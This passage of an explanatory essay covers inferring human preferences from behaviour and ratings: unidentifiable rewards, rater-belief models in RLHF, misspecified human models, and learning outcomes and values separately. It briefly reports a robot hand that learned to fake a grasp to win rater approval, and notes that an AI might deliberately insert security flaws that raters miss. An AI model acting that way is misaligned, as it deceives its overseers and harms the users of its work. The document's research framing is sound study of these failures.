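Users can try to correct the system themselves by deciding when to engage with it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a listener who wants calm music for work but listens longer to something else. This listener has a harder time steering the service towards calm music if many other users really prefer the alternative, because those users shape what the service plays by default.

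### The same actions from opposite goals

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that algorithms should infer mental states. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine what someone wants. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planning method p, which turns any reward function into a policy. If someone plans badly, their p turns their goals into actions that serve those goals poorly. The observer sees only the policy and tries to work out the pair (p, R) behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the person perfectly, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of data.

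Suppose the pantry's owner always picks Doritos over an apple when both are available. At least three explanations fit:

| How the owner plans | Reward for Doritos | Reward for an apple | Predicted choice | What would serve the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises R | 1 | 0 | Doritos | Stocking Doritos |
| Minimises −R | −1 | 0 | Doritos | Stocking only apples |
| Follows the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Doritos | Either |

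A person who follows the observed policy regardless of reward could have any reward function. So for every possible set of goals, some planning method produces exactly the observed behaviour.

Preferring the simplest theory that fits gives scientists little reason to reject the explanation that a person reliably does the opposite of what they want, ridiculous as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can be used to generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. All three explanations in the table are close to this minimum. Starting from a program for the policy, a few extra lines can define a reward R of 1 for whatever the policy does and an instruction to maximise it. Adding two minus signs gives the version that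 minimises −R, and the version that ignores rewards needs only the policy.

Most people would say that the owner enjoys Doritos, would rather eat fewer, and has weak self-control. That explanation probably takes a longer program, because the program has to specify how weak the self-control is and in which situations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this but don't prove it. They do prove that any explanation, including this sensible one, has a counterpart with the opposite goals that is about equally simple. The proof assumes a programming language in which it is easy to reverse a sign.

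A milder ambiguity remains even when the observer knows how someone plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that some changes to a reward function never affect behaviour. If all of a driver's trips start and end at home, adding 5 points for entering the city and deducting 5 for leaving it changes no trip's total. An observer therefore can't tell from the trips whether the driver likes being in the city, although the driver's choice of where to live might reveal it. Observing someone in new situations can reduce this kind of ambiguity, but it can't distinguish a person who maximises a reward function R from one who minimises −R, because the two would act identically in every situation.

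The three explanations give the same forecasts, so a pantry that only has to predict how many bags the owner will finish can use any of them, or a direct predictor. But a pantry meant to do what is good for the owner should act in opposite ways depending on whether the owner wants R or −R. A direct predictor requires no assumption about what the owner wants until someone uses it to decide what is good. If the designers score the pantry by how many bags the owner eats, they have assumed that the owner maximises R. A mental-state model includes an assumption about how the person plans from the start, usually noisy rationality, and its estimate of the person's goals depends on that assumption.

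People interpret each other's behaviour too, and they often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about goals and rationality that observation can't supply. One might be that people are usually sincere when they describe their own goals after some thought. The pantry's designers need an assumption like this to learn from a survey, because answering a survey is also behaviour. An owner who minimised their own reward would ask for fewer Doritos when they wanted more. If the designers assume sincerity, they can use a survey to distinguish the regretful owner from the contented one, though imperfectly, since people's stated values can change with the order of the questions.

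Researchers can also give people tasks with known goals and study how they behave. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that used such tasks to estimate how people turn goals into actions, including how consistently they choose the better option and what they expect their actions to do. For example, researchers could pay people to buy only what is on a shopping list, record which tempting items they buy anyway, and allow for similar lapses when interpreting ordinary shopping. This assumes that people lapse in the same way when they pursue their own goals.

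When several reward functions still fit the behaviour, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose the contented owner values large bags at 10 and small bags at 7, the regretful owner values them at −10 and 4, and both value no bags at 0. The pantry would then order small bags, because they are worth at least 4 to either owner. But if it must also allow for the opposite of each owner's values, small bags could be worth −7 and large bags −10, so it would order nothing. This rule therefore works only if other assumptions have already ruled out the reversed values.

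### What a rater believes

These problems also affect training on human feedback. Raters say directly what they think is good, but their ratings also depend on what they think the AI did. In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, and some raters approved because they thought the hand was holding it. A prediction of approval would be correct here, but a robot trained to win approval would learn to fake the grasp.

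In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose attributing the rating to what the rater believed had happened. If raters thought that the hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that they value holding it. Lang and Forré's *belief model* lists the features that a rater cares about. For each feature ω, it specifies the feature's actual strength λ(ω) in the AI's behaviour and the strength ε(ω) that the rater believes it has. If R(ω) is how much the rater values the feature, then

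rating = Σ ε(ω) R(ω) and true value = Σ λ(ω) R(ω).

The designers use the ratings to solve for R, then use R to calculate the true value.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns a rater who overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code. Suppose the rater values working code at 3, simplicity at 1 and a security flaw at −5, and rates four programs:

| Program | Actual features | Features the rater believes it has | Rating | True value |
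|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 3 | 3 |
| B | Works, simple | Works, simple | 4 | 4 |
| C | Works, flawed | Works | 3 | −2 |
| D | Works, flawed | Works, flawed | −2 | −2 |

If the designers have ratings only for A, B and C and ignore beliefs, they will conclude that the rater doesn't mind flaws, because C scored as well as A. With the belief model, they will see that the rating for C contains no information about flaws, because the rater didn't see one. They still can't tell how much flaws matter, because any value fits the ratings, even a positive one. An AI trained on their estimate might therefore put flaws in deliberately.

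Program D resolves this. The rater noticed its flaw, so 3 + R(flaw) = −2, which gives R(flaw) = −5 and a true value of −2 for C. Designers who ignored the rater's beliefs would have two identical programs with ratings of 3 and −2. The best fit would average the ratings and value both programs at 0.5, so flawed code would still look slightly worthwhile.

Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity comes from changes to R that would not alter any rating. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the examples are varied enough to reveal the value of every combination of features that can occur. The rater can therefore be wrong about some examples, as with C, as long as other examples supply the missing information.

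The method requires designers to know what the rater believes and what the AI actually did, including the flaw the rater missed. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact belief model if it can represent the rater's true beliefs and values. But the broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity, so it may need more varied examples. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and they have not tested this.

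Raters' preferences may also depend on what they think the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. A car trained on that preference could go over the edge if it drives clumsily.

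To find out whether such beliefs affect real ratings, they randomly assigned 259 people to see a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious clip in each pair. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. After attention checks and balancing, the analysis covered only 46 people per group and the answers participants were extremely confident about. Because these exclusions came after the random assignment, the groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

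Dandekar and colleagues also used simulated raters to train an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The agent moved at random some of the time, and the raters made different assumptions about how often. When half of its moves were random, the agent scored −7.4 on average if the raters knew this and −8.5 if they assumed it had perfect control. But when 10% of its moves were random, the agent scored higher if the raters assumed perfect control (3.1) than if they knew the true rate (1.5).

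A rater who prefers the cautious clip may therefore value safety highly or distrust this particular car. Two raters with these different reasons would disagree about a more capable car. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an AI's known limits and regularly showing them how it currently behaves.

### When the model of the person is wrong

In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan calls the assumption that people are noisily rational "completely wrong", though sometimes useful. Errors in this assumption can distort the inferred reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. At worst, this kind of mistake leads the robot to infer the opposite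 of the true reward.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. If a robot assumes this person is noisily rational, it concludes that the nearby reward is worth about as much as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person did much more harm than the person's irrationality.

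Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a nearly correct model of human behaviour doesn't always give a nearly correct reward. Suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the only record shows a setting of 0.7. Under the assumed model, this suggests that they want a high setting. But suppose that when the real person wants a setting near 0, they are a billion times more likely than the model expects to choose one within a tiny range around 0.7. If the range is narrow enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the assumed model is almost exactly right. Yet the record of 0.7 is now strong evidence that they want a setting near 0.

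Real people are unlikely to have a quirk in exactly the place where the data happen to fall. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a more hopeful result, which requires people's choices to depend smoothly on their goals. Roughly, if raising the value of some goal makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. In this case,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

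where D measures how far the person's action probabilities differ from the assumed ones, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving D halves the limit on the error. Dragan thinks that the smoothness condition is probably false for people, but nearly true.

Hong and colleagues checked this with recordings of 10 people trying to land a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers built a policy that imitated these players, then tried to infer the landing pad's location from the policy's behaviour. They did this with a series of models of the pilot, ranging from near-perfect piloting to the imitation policy itself. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the more accurate the inferred location. This is encouraging, but real attempts to improve a model of people would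 not move so directly towards the truth.

The hopeful theorem also assumes that the correct model of the person would identify a single reward. This sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the same behaviour fits opposite goals equally well. More behavioural data and better models can make the inferred reward more accurate, but only given normative assumptions about how to distinguish what someone wants from what they do by mistake.

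### Forecasting outcomes and valuing them separately

Designers can use a direct predictor to forecast what will happen and separate evidence to judge how good it would be. Suppose the pantry forecasts that its owner will eat six bags of Doritos a week if it stocks large bags, two if it stocks small ones, and none if it stocks none. At a calm moment, it asks the owner to score a week with each amount, and the owner gives −5, 3 and 0, so the pantry should stock small bags. The designers can check the forecasts against what the owner eats, and ask for new scores if the owner's goals change. Using the scores still relies on the normative assumption that the owner's calm judgement counts for more than what they reach for in the evening.

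In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) developed a method intended for assistive devices such as exoskeletons, wearable frames that help people move. Existing methods can learn which settings a user prefers but not why, so changing the device usually means running new trials. Their method learns two parts together, a map from the device's control policy to measurable outcomes, such as how much energy the user uses, and a reward function over those outcomes.

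In each round, the device runs a new policy, sensors measure the outcomes, and the user says whether they prefer the new policy to the previous one. The measurements improve the outcome map, and the user's answer improves the reward function. The method then uses both to estimate which trial would most reduce its remaining uncertainty about close preferences, and picks the next policy accordingly. At the end, it uses both to choose the policy with the highest expected reward, without further trials.

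Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated users with eight outcomes each. The table shows how many comparisons the method needed to predict a user's preferences with 10% error, for each way of choosing trials.

| How the method chose the next trial | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| By what the answer would reveal about the reward alone | 563 |
| By the effect on uncertainty about both parts | 413 |

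At two minutes each, even 413 comparisons would take almost 14 hours. Most of these comparisons were used to distinguish outcomes that the user valued almost equally. On a test that left out the closest pairs, about 50 comparisons were enough.

The separation was useful when the device changed. Park and Collins restricted the available control settings in 210 ways and had the method choose a new policy each time using what it had already learned. Its choices came closer to the best available policy than those based on the other two ways of selecting trials.

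Leaving out an outcome that users cared about increased the error sharply, while including irrelevant ones did only modest harm, so designers should measure any outcome that could plausibly matter. For the pantry, a list of outcomes that covered taste and cost but not health would produce a misleading reward function, however many comparisons the owner made.

Park and Collins have not yet tried the method with people. Their simulated users had complicated preferences, gave noisy answers and gradually adapted to the device, but they always judged policies by the outcomes they had experienced. A real user might prefer a setting because it feels impressive for two minutes, then find it tiring after an hour. Some outcomes are also harder to notice than whether an exoskeleton helps someone walk. Users can't feel a security flaw in their code, so the designers need another way to detect outcomes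 like that.
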